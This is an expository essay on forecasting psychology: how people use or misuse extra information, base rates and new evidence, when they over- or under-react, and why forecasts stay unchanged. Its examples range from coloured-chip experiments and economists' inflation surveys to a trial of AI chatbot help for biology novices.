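The students may also have been right not to respond to the extra information. A share price usually already reflects a company's published accounts, and the location of its headquarters has little to do with next quarter's returns. Their mistake was to think they now knew more of what mattered, an error that Oehler and colleagues call an information illusion.

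In other settings, extra information of little value has made forecasts worse. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal report two experiments on how people forecast sales during a promotion. The forecasters could have made a sensible forecast by adding the average increase from past promotions to a statistical forecast of ordinary sales, both of which they had. They also received other figures and written information about the coming promotion, all of low or unknown predictive value. They misinterpreted this material, and it distracted them from the average increase.

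A reasonable person might adjust a forecast in response to new information without good evidence for the change. Suppose promotions raise sales by 50% on average, and a forecaster predicts 80% for the next one after hearing that a celebrity will front it. The forecaster has no data on how celebrities affect sales. If some of the past promotions also had celebrities, the average already includes part of their effect.

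Forecasters can also give too much weight to the latest promotion. Suppose the true effect varies between products with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the average of 50%, and luck adds a standard deviation of 20 points to any single result. If a product's last promotion raised sales by 90%, the best forecast for its next one is

(20² × 50 + 10² × 90) / (20² + 10²) = 58%

because one noisy result deserves only a fifth of the weight. Fildes and colleagues cite evidence that companies mostly use the latest result. This fits an older finding by Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, that people predict whatever outcome best resembles the evidence in front of them, with little regard for how reliable the evidence is or how common the outcome is.

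Irrelevant details can also weaken people's response to relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this in 1981 and called it the *dilution effect*. One possible explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them. Suppose the report about the union halls, which should move the port forecaster from 0.30 to 0.46, also mentions that the union's headquarters is a brick building, a detail with a likelihood ratio of 1. On the log-odds scale, the evidence about the halls adds 0.69 and the building adds 0, so the forecast should still rise to 0.46. A forecaster who averages the two adds only 0.35, which raises the forecast to 0.38.

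Forecasters who average pieces of evidence can even lower their forecast after seeing more evidence in its favor. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a forecast from 0.30 to 0.63, and further independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5 should raise it to 0.72. Someone who averages the two ends up at 0.51, below the 0.63 they would have reached from the stronger evidence alone. Lawyers and salespeople who add a weak argument to a strong one may therefore weaken their case.

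Dilution makes forecasts too moderate, but the celebrity detail makes them too extreme, perhaps because forecasters treat the two useless facts differently. A brick building suggests nothing about a strike, so mentioning it can only weaken the effect of the other evidence. A celebrity suggests success, so forecasters may count that detail as evidence and neglect the average.

People sometimes forecast worse when they are given a fact that seems obviously relevant. In a real-money betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans who knew the teams' names earned less but still believed the names helped them. One possible explanation comes from Kelly and Simmons (2014), who argue in *Making detailed predictions makes predictions worse* that thinking about details makes an event feel unique, so people ask what will happen this time and forget what usually happens.

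### Base rates, feedback and a business's own sales

If people neglect how often things usually happen, telling them should improve their forecasts. The Monkey Cage's *Two Lessons for Improving Forecasts* (2012) reports an experiment by Kelsey Woerner, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College. Each week for four weeks, 308 people made probability forecasts about the Dow Jones stock index, the US unemployment rate, President Obama's approval rating and the price of oil. Woerner gave one group *base rates*, meaning how often changes of various sizes had occurred over the previous year. She told a second group how far off their forecasts had been the week before, and gave a third group nothing extra. On average, people who received base rates or feedback were 10 or 15% more accurate than those who received neither.

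Although 308 people is a good number, they all forecast the same four series over the same four weeks, so the result rests on at most 16 outcomes. If those weeks were calm, a reminder that large changes are rare would have helped more than it usually does. The published summary gives no results for confidence.

In a much larger experiment, giving people a single number improved their predictions. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked about 6,200 German adults and 127 economics professors to predict what share of people in a separate survey had wanted more spending on schools. The true figure was 77%. The professors predicted 65% on average, and members of the public with no help predicted 47%. Another 1,019 members of the public, who were first told that 78% had wanted more spending in a similar survey in 2019, predicted 53%.

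The number helped, but far less than it could have, since anyone who simply repeated it would have missed the truth by only one percentage point. On average, people moved about a fifth of the way from 47% to 78%, although the average doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or one person in five adopted the figure outright. Looking for information without this kind of guidance was less useful. Members of the public who reported searching online were not consistently more accurate than those who didn't, while those who reported more effort did better. But people chose whether to search, and those who knew least may have had the most reason to do so.

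The most thorough test of whether better data improves forecasts involved business owners. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected sales forecasts for the coming quarter from 6,594 American firms between 2019 and 2024 and compared them with a payment company's records. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual sales, and on average they were 16% too optimistic. The owners were also overconfident, expecting about half the true variance.

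Bloom and colleagues then ran four randomized trials. In one, they showed some owners a dashboard of their own recent sales before asking for a forecast. The share of forecasts within 10% of the truth rose by about two percentage points, and the owners became less optimistic and less overconfident. This is the opposite of what happened to the football experts, perhaps because the dashboard showed owners how much their sales go up and down.

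The gain had disappeared by later surveys. The trial had only got owners to look at a dashboard they could already open whenever they liked. Counting just the rewards for accurate forecasts, Bloom and colleagues estimate that using the dashboard was worth about $500 an hour, and they suggest that owners were too confident in their own knowledge to think it would help. Larger rewards also had a small, temporary effect, with each extra $100 raising the share of accurate forecasts by 0.9 points. Forecasting training and an exercise in imagining different scenarios had no measurable effect.

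### What separates useful information from the rest?

Heuer divides new information into four types. The first two are more detail about factors an analyst is already considering and additional factors that turn out not to matter much. He argues that these make up most of what analysts read and barely improve accuracy, but raise confidence because the conclusion seems to rest on so much material. Accuracy depends on the other two types, which are the correct values of the most important factors and an understanding of which factors those are and how they work together.

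This division fits the experiments fairly well. Most of the handicappers' later facts were probably of the first two types, and base rates help people understand how events usually turn out. But the division is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. The students in the stock experiment thought the accounts and company details were relevant, and they could not have learned otherwise from the material.

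Some facts are obviously important enough to override a statistical forecast. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a model that predicts whether a person will go to the cinema. Someone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should overrule the model, however good it is. Similarly, a manager may know about a supply shortage that is missing from the sales data. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews the research on such cases. In a 1990 study of five companies, managers' forecasts accounted for about 25% of the variation that statistical models had left unexplained. Another study found that practitioners who knew the particular product made significantly more accurate forecasts, while those who knew only the industry did not.

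The size of an adjustment gives some clue to whether the forecaster knows something important that the model leaves out. At a British drug company in Feddersen's review, large downward adjustments improved the statistical forecasts, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse on average. A manager who cuts a forecast by half probably has a specific reason. Small increases may reflect a habit of tinkering or a wish for good news. Even a specific reason helps only if the model doesn't already account for it, because a manager who adjusts for a promotion that the model includes will count it twice.

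Good information can also be too hard to use. In one laboratory study that Feddersen describes, people forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach using temperature data. They paid more attention to the temperatures when these predicted sales well, but still used them less effectively than they could have and did not learn to give them more weight over time. In another study, people had to forecast the number of passengers on a train from the number of criminals on board. The two numbers rose and fell in a regular pattern, but at different times and by different amounts. People forecast each series quite well from its own history, but much worse when they had to work out one from the other.

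Rumours are even harder to use, because the forecaster also has to judge the source. In one experiment, business students used correct rumours well and soon identified false ones. In another, people kept acting on rumours that got the direction of a change right only 62.5% of the time. Acting on them was reasonable in itself, since they gave a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for the direction if they were equally reliable about rises and falls. But they didn't include the size of the change, so people had to guess how far to adjust.

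Forecasters with one good clue can do nearly as well as those with years of knowledge. Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, asked Turkish and English students to predict the results of English soccer matches. The Turkish students knew very little about the sport in England, so they picked the teams whose names or cities they had heard of. They did about as well as the English students. Recognition was a useful clue because successful clubs tend to become famous abroad, and much of what the English students knew about form, injuries and managers apparently added little to it.

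## Do people move too little or too far when the evidence changes?

Researchers could judge the football experts' accuracy and confidence but not the size of their revisions, because nobody knew exactly how much each new statistic should have changed their forecasts. In experiments with bags of coloured chips, anyone who knows what is in the bags can calculate the correct revision. In the first such experiments, in the 1960s, people revised their judgments too little. Later work found that people revise too much when the evidence is weak, and that they often give too little weight to what they already knew.

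### Two weights in one update

The economist David Grether, in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980), described people's updates with an equation that researchers still use:

posterior log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where *a* and *b* are both 1. Someone with *b* below 1 infers too little from the evidence, and someone with *b* above 1 infers too much. Someone with *a* below 1 gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Someone with *a* above 1 gives the prior too much weight, and so grows surer of an opinion without new evidence. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* by regression from many updates in which they know the prior and the likelihood ratio.

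The table applies the equation to the union hall report, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, for forecasters who start at 0.30 or 0.70.

| a | b | New forecast from 0.30 | New forecast from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

A forecaster who neglects only the prior (a = 0.5, b = 1) moves too far when the evidence contradicts the prior and too little when it agrees. One who gives half weight to both the prior and the evidence rises from 0.30 to 0.48, almost exactly the correct distance. Their evidence sensitivity of 1.1 looks about right, even though they infer only half of what they should from the report. If the same forecaster starts at 0.70, they lower the forecast after reading evidence that a strike is coming.

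A single revision therefore can't show which error a person is making. Researchers can start people at a prior of 0.5, where the prior log-odds are zero and *a* has no effect, or test them from several priors. The same precaution applies to tests of AI forecasters.

### Conservatism

Phillips and Edwards, in *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966), asked people to judge from a series of poker chips which kind of bag the chips came from. Edwards published the standard example two years later. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. What is the probability that this is the mostly red bag?

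Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give a ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and a probability of 0.97. Most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8. Because the prior is 0.5, b is the only parameter that affects the answer, and these answers imply a b between 0.25 and 0.41. Edwards called this *conservatism* and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as they should after one.

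An answer of 0.75 doesn't prove that someone misjudged the evidence. They may dislike giving extreme probabilities, or they may have noticed that two thirds of the chips were red and answered close to that proportion. A low average can also come from mixing people who update correctly with people who don't change their estimates at all, perhaps for different reasons.

Benjamin's review *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019) concludes that under-inference is "by far the dominant direction of bias" in such experiments. For the simplest kind, with two possible states and two equally informative signals, it draws on 500 sets of trials from 21 papers. It also finds that under-inference is worse when each signal is stronger. But Augenblick and colleagues noticed that when an experiment in the review showed people a single signal, that signal was never weaker than a draw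 from a 60/40 mix. Much of the news forecasters read is probably weaker than that.

### When does under-reaction turn into over-reaction?

Griffin and Tversky proposed an answer in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguished the *strength* of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its *weight*, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight is how well the writer knows the candidate. They argued that people respond mainly to strength and adjust too little for weight, and so over-react to a striking result from a small sample and under-react to a modest result from a large one.

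Researchers told people that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads, because each has five more heads than tails. The likelihood ratio in both cases is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the correct probability that the coin favours heads is 0.88. People typically answered about 0.9 after five heads in five spins but only about 0.6 after 19 in 33.

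Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied situations that can change while people watch. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls, which at first came from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, the process had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue bin, and participants judged whether it had switched. The researchers varied the chance of a switch from 2% to 20% and the mix of colours from 60/40 to 90/10, and told participants both values. Participants paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these features of the system, a pattern Massey and Wu called *system neglect*.

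Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2% and the bins are mixed 60/40, the probability that the process has switched is only 0.03. If the chance is 20% and the mix is 90/10, it is 0.69. Someone who says 0.30 in both cases over-reacts in the first and under-reacts in the second. Massey and Wu found over-reaction mostly in stable systems with noisy signals and under-reaction mostly in unstable systems with clear signals.

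Augenblick and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on large samples or changing systems. People usually know whether news is good or bad for an outcome but have only a rough idea of how much it matters. If they know their estimate is rough, they will sensibly adjust it towards the strength of typical news. They therefore overestimate the strength of weak news and underestimate that of strong news.

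They tested this by showing 500 people one card from one of two equally likely decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Each deck had 337 or 1,665 cards, so people couldn't easily work out the proportions in their heads. On average, people treated a card with a log likelihood ratio of S as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The next table gives the answers this formula implies.

| Correct probability after one card | Answer from the fitted curve | Evidence sensitivity |
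|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.511 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 | 1.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The over-reaction is large as a ratio but small in absolute terms. Giving a probability of 0.511 when the correct answer is 0.505 barely affects accuracy on one question. The error matters more for someone who reads weak news every day and adjusts their forecast a little too far each time.

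The result held in a second experiment with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and in a third with 500 basketball fans. The fans learned a team's chance of winning from a given point in a game and revised it after each made or missed shot. Augenblick and colleagues compared the fans' answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. Fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight, and shots in the last quarter less than two thirds of it.

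Betting prices on about 260,000 sporting events followed a similar pattern, moving more than the fall in uncertainty justified early in games and mostly less later. S&P 500 option prices also moved too much until about two weeks before expiry. This evidence is less conclusive than the experiments because nobody can observe how strong each piece of news was, so the researchers used the time left as a substitute. The excess movement could also come from traders neglecting their priors.

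The three explanations overlap, but they make different predictions in particular cases. Five heads in five spins and 19 in 33 have the same likelihood ratio, so people would respond to them equally if only the overall strength of the evidence mattered, but they don't. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed that people react less to several cards than to a single card that provides equally strong evidence. The reduction was about the same at every strength, so it appears to be a separate error that adds to the one they describe.

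System neglect makes a different prediction when only the chance of a switch changes. With bins mixed 75/25, a blue ball always has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first blue ball should raise the probability of a switch to 0.06 if the chance of a switch is 2%, and to 0.43 if it is 20%. People who neglect that chance will estimate too high a probability in the first case and too low a probability in the second, even though the ball is equally strong evidence in both. In Grether's equation this error is in the prior, so a forecaster could make it even after judging every news story correctly.

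In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) offer a newer explanation, which differs on complicated problems. They argue that people first simplify a problem by attending to its most noticeable features, then process what is left imprecisely. Their model predicts over-reaction when the problem is complex. Augenblick and colleagues made their card problem more complicated by using decks that were not mirror images of each other. People became less sensitive to the strength of the evidence, so they over-reacted more to weak cards but also under-reacted more to strong ones. Comparing the two explanations would require a test with strong evidence in a complicated setting.

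### What happens when the evidence comes in a story?

Unlike drawn cards, the news mixes useful facts with colourful ones. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, reproduced this mixture in an experiment with known likelihoods. They randomly assigned 379 people to one of three versions of the same problem. In the first, people investigated thefts in a small town with two suspects. Some clues named a suspect, such as a report that the suspect had gambling debts. Others named nobody, such as a report that the thief had taken rare coins. The second version told the same story but replaced the clues that named nobody with a message that there was no new information. In the third, people saw coloured balls and had to say which of two urns they came from.

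Participants stated a prior and then revised it after each of ten signals. Each signal pointed to the right suspect with probability 0.45, to the wrong suspect with probability 0.30, and to neither with probability 0.25. Participants knew these probabilities. A signal that pointed to a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should have raised a forecast of 0.50 for that suspect to 0.60. A signal that pointed to neither should not have changed any forecast.

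| | Story with irrelevant clues | Story with "no information" messages | Coloured balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on prior (a) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Weight on diagnostic signals (b) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| How often people revised after an irrelevant signal | 76% | 62% | 64% |
| Average size of change after an irrelevant signal | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

People over-reacted to diagnostic signals in every version. In the story with irrelevant clues, a single signal moved someone from 0.50 to about 0.71. People also gave their priors too little weight, although the screen reminded them of every earlier signal, and gave extra weight to signals that agreed with what they already thought. According to the estimates for coloured balls, someone at 0.80 would fall to 0.55 after one opposing ball, when the correct answer is 0.73. After one supporting ball, they would rise to 0.88, close to the correct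 0.86.

This seems to contradict fifty years of evidence for conservatism, but the signals were weaker than in most of the older experiments. Augenblick and colleagues also found over-reaction to signals this weak, but much less, with a b of about 1.1.

Part of the difference could come from people who jumped to certainty. Albertazzi and colleagues had to replace answers of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99 to calculate log-odds, and a few such answers can raise the estimate of b considerably. But they also fitted updating rules to each person separately, with different rules for people who jumped to the extremes. Among everyone else, the average b was still between 1.7 and 3.3, depending on the version and the rule.

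Many people responded to the irrelevant clues by moving their estimates to exactly 0.5, even if they had been far from it. This *reset* rule fitted 37% of people in the story with irrelevant clues, 22% of those who saw coloured balls and 9% of those who received "no information" messages. It differs from the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. For example, a port forecaster who puts the chance of a strike at 0.46 and resets after learning that the union has a brick headquarters will raise the forecast to 0.50.

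People who reset to 0.5 might only have meant "I don't know". An answer of 0.5 earned 75 points whichever suspect was guilty, so people unsure of the right probability could choose it to avoid risk. But when a diagnostic signal came next, people on average answered as if they were starting again from 0.5. Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who reset the way the participants did but otherwise updated correctly. These simulated people needed a median of 74 signals to reach 0.95 or 0.05 in the story with irrelevant clues, but only 42 with "no information" messages.

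The card experiment could not have detected resets of this kind. When Augenblick and colleagues used two identical decks, so that the card was useless, 96% of people correctly answered 50%. But everyone had started at 50%, so people who reset would have given the same answer as people who ignored the card.

### Why do economists' forecasts look sluggish on average?

In urn experiments, people infer what is true now, whereas forecasters have to predict what will happen. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, had people do both tasks in the same setting. People under-reacted to evidence when they inferred the hidden state and over-reacted when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. Fan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to people using different rules of thumb for the two tasks.

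A person's estimate of the probability that a firm is strong should be consistent with their forecast of its growth. Suppose strong firms grow by 10% a year on average and weak firms don't grow at all. If good results should raise the probability that a firm is strong from 0.5 to 0.7, they should also raise the growth forecast from 5% to 7%. Someone who responds to those results with a probability of 0.6 and a forecast of 9% has moved the probability too little and the forecast too far.

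Researchers can't calculate the right revision to a real inflation forecast, but they can check whether revisions predict errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko did this in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), using the equation

actual value − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast)

If β is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecast should have moved more; if β is negative, the forecast moved too far. They found a β of about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast in a survey of American professionals. When that forecast had risen by 0.4 percentage points, inflation tended to come in 0.48 points above the new forecast, so the revision was less than half as large as it should have been.

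Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) and mostly found a negative β. So individual forecasters tended to move too far, even though their average forecast didn't move far enough.

Both can be true if forecasters have different information. Suppose inflation is usually about 2%, with a standard deviation of one point, and each economist has a private estimate of next year's figure whose error also has a standard deviation of one point. An economist whose estimate is 4% should forecast 3%, because the estimate is no more reliable than the usual figure. If inflation will in fact be 4% and there are many economists, their errors cancel and their estimates average 4%. Their forecasts average only 3%, even though each economist has updated correctly.

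The table gives the β that this example produces when economists put different weights on their private estimates.

| Weight on private estimate | β for individual forecasts | β for the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.7, every economist over-reacts, but the average forecast still moves too little. A positive β for an average forecast therefore doesn't show that anyone under-reacted.

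A negative β for individuals is better evidence of over-reaction, but random variation in forecasts can also produce one. If an economist's forecast is too high by chance, both the upward revision and the later error in the opposite direction will be larger. In the example, random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 points would give economists who otherwise update correctly a β of about −0.15. To tell how much of a negative β is real over-reaction, one would need to know how much the forecasts vary by chance.

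Professionals may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs, such as protecting their reputations. Lustenhouwer and Salle (2022), in *Forecast revisions in the presence of news*, removed those reasons by paying people in a laboratory only for accuracy. Groups of ten forecast an economy's output over 80 periods after seeing news about future government spending. Again, the average forecast under-reacted while individual forecasts over-reacted.

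Private information can't explain the sluggish average in that experiment, because everyone saw the same news. But participants had to learn how strongly spending affected output. They improved steadily, although they never learned the full effect. Perhaps different readings of the same news can make the average sluggish, as private estimates do in the inflation example.

Individuals over-react more in some settings than in others. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that surveys find more under-reaction at short horizons and for series whose changes last, and more over-reaction at long horizons and for series whose changes soon fade. This fits the idea that people treat all news as moderately informative. If 90% of a surprise lasts from one quarter to the next, a forecast for next quarter should move by 0.9 points for every point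 of surprise. If only 30% lasts each quarter, a forecast for a year ahead should move by less than 0.01 points. Someone who moves by half a point in both cases under-reacts in the first and over-reacts in the second.

People don't always over-react to a series whose changes fade quickly. *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment* (Andries, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment experiment with simulated returns, in which the previous return did not help predict the next. Participants still based their forecasts on the last return when they thought they had nothing better to use. When they thought a second variable on the screen could predict returns, the same people used it and stopped relying on the last return.

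Their investments responded too weakly to their own forecasts in both cases. A researcher who saw only the investments would have concluded that these people always under-react to information, and would have missed almost all of their over-reaction to past returns.

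## Why do people leave a forecast where it was?

When a forecast doesn't change after new information comes out, the forecaster may have missed the information, found it too hard to use, doubted it, believed it but thought it had little to do with the event, or changed their mind without updating the forecast. The reported number is the same in every case, so researchers need other ways to find out which of these happened.

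### News that forecasters miss

Even professional forecasters miss some news. Le Bihan and Andrade (2010), in *Inattentive Professional Forecasters*, estimated that about 20% of the economists who answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey are inattentive to the new information released each quarter. In the published article of the same name, Le Bihan and Andrade (2013) add that forecasters disagree even when they update, so they must differ in more than whether they have seen the news.

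An economist may also read a release carefully and decide to change nothing. Clements (2011), in *Do Professional Forecasters Pay Attention to Data Releases?*, found a way to tell this apart from inattention, using an American survey from 1981 to 2008. In the third quarter of each year, forecasters give figures for the second, third and fourth quarters and for the whole year. They don't give a figure for the first quarter, because the government has already published one, though it may since have revised it. The first-quarter figure they used can be found by subtraction.

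Suppose a forecaster reports 100, 102 and 104 for the last three quarters and 404 for the year. The first quarter must then be 98. If the government first published 98 but has since revised it to 99, the forecaster has used an outdated figure. Clements looked for this pattern across many forecasters and variables, and found that as a group they did not always use the latest revisions. It seems unlikely that they were instead predicting further revisions, because they usually repeated the official figure for the most recent quarter.

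### Evidence that is hard to use

People also respond less to information when it takes work to understand. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich asked 1,036 US residents in June 2020 to predict inflation over the next 12 months. Each person then saw a real forecast by one professional and how often that professional had recently been wrong by more than one percentage point. They could then revise their own prediction.

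People saw the professional's forecast as a single number, as four quarterly rates they had to combine, as a graph without printed values, or as a graph of the four quarterly rates. For each percentage point between their own prediction and the professional's, people moved about 0.86 points toward it when they saw the single number, 0.77 with the quarterly rates, 0.62 with the graph, and 0.47 with the graph of quarterly rates.

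Beckmann and colleagues explain this with a model in which people know they may misread or miscalculate, so they give the result less weight. Some of that caution is reasonable, since a graph is harder to read exactly. But if the professional's errors have a standard deviation of one point and misreading the graph adds an error of 0.3 points, a correct response would fall only from 0.86 to about 0.85. People didn't report feeling less sure of their predictions after seeing the complicated versions, so asking about confidence would not have revealed the problem.

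Complexity can't fully explain unchanged forecasts. Across all the versions, 328 people did not change their prediction, and some of them may already have agreed with the professional. A larger response also did not mean a more accurate forecast. The average prediction fell from 2.6% to 2.1%, towards the professionals' forecasts, but US consumer prices rose 5.4% over the following year. People who ignored the professionals would often have been more accurate, although it would not have been fair to call that good judgment in June 2020.

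### Reading evidence to fit a belief

A forecaster who understands the evidence may still decide that it is poor. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. Afterwards, both sides said their views had become stronger.

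Later researchers have found the biased ratings more consistently than they have found the stronger views. In 1993, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues found that people reported becoming more extreme, but their attitudes measured before and after reading showed little sign of it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People generally moved slightly in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they had started on. These experiments mostly measured attitudes, and a person's attitude to the death penalty depends on more than whether they think it deters murder.

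The biased ratings may be rational. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the death penalty deters murder. She also thinks that half of all studies on the question are sound, that sound studies get the right answer 80% of the time, and that the rest are no better than a coin toss. If she reads one study on each side, Bayes' rule gives a 0.55 chance that the study she agrees with is sound and a 0.35 chance that the other is. But the two results cancel, so her probability of deterrence should stay at 0.8.

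She would be wrong to use her belief to decide how far to trust each study, then update on the studies as if those trust levels were independent of that belief. If she did, her probability would rise to 0.84, while that of an opponent who started at 0.2 and reasoned the same way would fall to 0.16. Lord and his colleagues similarly thought it reasonable to judge new evidence by what one already knows, but not to then treat that evidence as further support for the original belief.

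### The Active Site survey

A forecaster can accept a result and still think it is weak evidence about the event. The Active Site survey shows how hard it is to judge whether such a forecaster is right. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

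Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict them. The median predictions were 27% with chatbots and 12% without. The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and estimated this risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

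Most forecasters lowered their predictions for future trials, so they accepted the trial's result. Their median prediction for people with chatbots in a 2026 repeat of the trial fell to 7%. Many of those who kept their outbreak estimate therefore probably thought the trial had little bearing on outbreaks, or would have changed their estimate by too little to report.

The forecasters treated such trials as relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine different results from a 2026 trial with newer models, their median outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people with chatbots succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. In the real trial, they had predicted 27% and the result was 5%, a gap about as large as the one between the first two cases. If they had lowered their forecasts by the ratio between the risks in those two cases, the median would have fallen from 0.3% to about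 0.13%. It fell about half that far on the log-odds scale.

This comparison isn't a fair test of under-reaction. The original 0.3% already allowed for the possibility of a disappointing result. A 2026 trial would also use newer models and take place closer to 2028, so it should affect the forecast more. In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI had gained several specific abilities. A real trial only estimates what AI can do, so it leaves doubts that the assumption removed.

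The trial's estimate was imprecise because only nine people completed the core tasks, four with chatbots and five without. That split is about three times as likely if chatbots make no difference as if they multiply the success rate by 2.25, the ratio between the two median predictions. Still, Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the true ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes 2.25. When they combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

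Suppose that before the trial, a forecaster thought chatbots were equally likely to make no difference or to multiply success by 2.25. They put the outbreak risk at 0.2% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, which averages to 0.3%. After the trial, the second case has a probability of 25%, so the outbreak risk should fall to 0.25%. A forecaster who rounds to one decimal place could reasonably report either 0.2% or 0.3%.

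The trial was much stronger evidence about how hard the work is. If 27% of novices with chatbots could complete it, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 in that group would succeed is about one in a million. But the question also covered other sources of outbreak risk, such as accidents in professional laboratories. If a forecaster had attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices, ruling them out entirely would only lower the forecast to 0.2%.

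The small change was not clearly a mistake, and for some forecasters it may have been too large. The survey cannot show how much of it came from the trial, because the forecasters also saw one another's predictions and no comparison group answered again without seeing the results. The outcome won't show whether the change was the right size either, because even if the true risk is 0.2%, a forecast of 0.3% adds only 0.000001 to the expected Brier score.

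The number of people who leave their forecast unchanged also depends on how researchers define a change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then rated it again nine months later. The institute reports that 74% of them stayed within one point of their first forecast. But one point on this scale separates "technology of the decade" from "technology of the century", and the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

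### Changing one's mind but not the forecast

Professional forecasters also have reasons to keep a published forecast when they no longer believe it. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) studied a Bloomberg survey in which about 100 institutions a year forecast US inflation. Users can see each institution's name and current forecast, as well as the average forecast. Between 2010 and 2019, forecasters changed their forecast in only 43% of months, although the government published a new inflation figure every month.

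Inattention could also explain unchanged forecasts, but Baley and Turen found signs that forecasters had noticed the news. Forecasters often updated a longer-term inflation forecast and left the short-term one unchanged, even though inflation tends to persist. Rounding to one decimal place explained some of the unchanged forecasts, but similar gaps appeared in another survey that allowed three decimal places.

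In Baley and Turen's model, forecasters keep updating their beliefs but face a penalty whenever they change the published number. They may have to justify the change to clients or worry about looking indecisive. They also prefer to stay close to the average forecast. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* describes a forecaster who has published an inflation forecast of 2%. If they now believe inflation will be 2.5% but expect the average forecast to be 1.5%, they stay at 2%. If they now believe it will be 1.5% and expect an average of 2%, they move to 1.7%.

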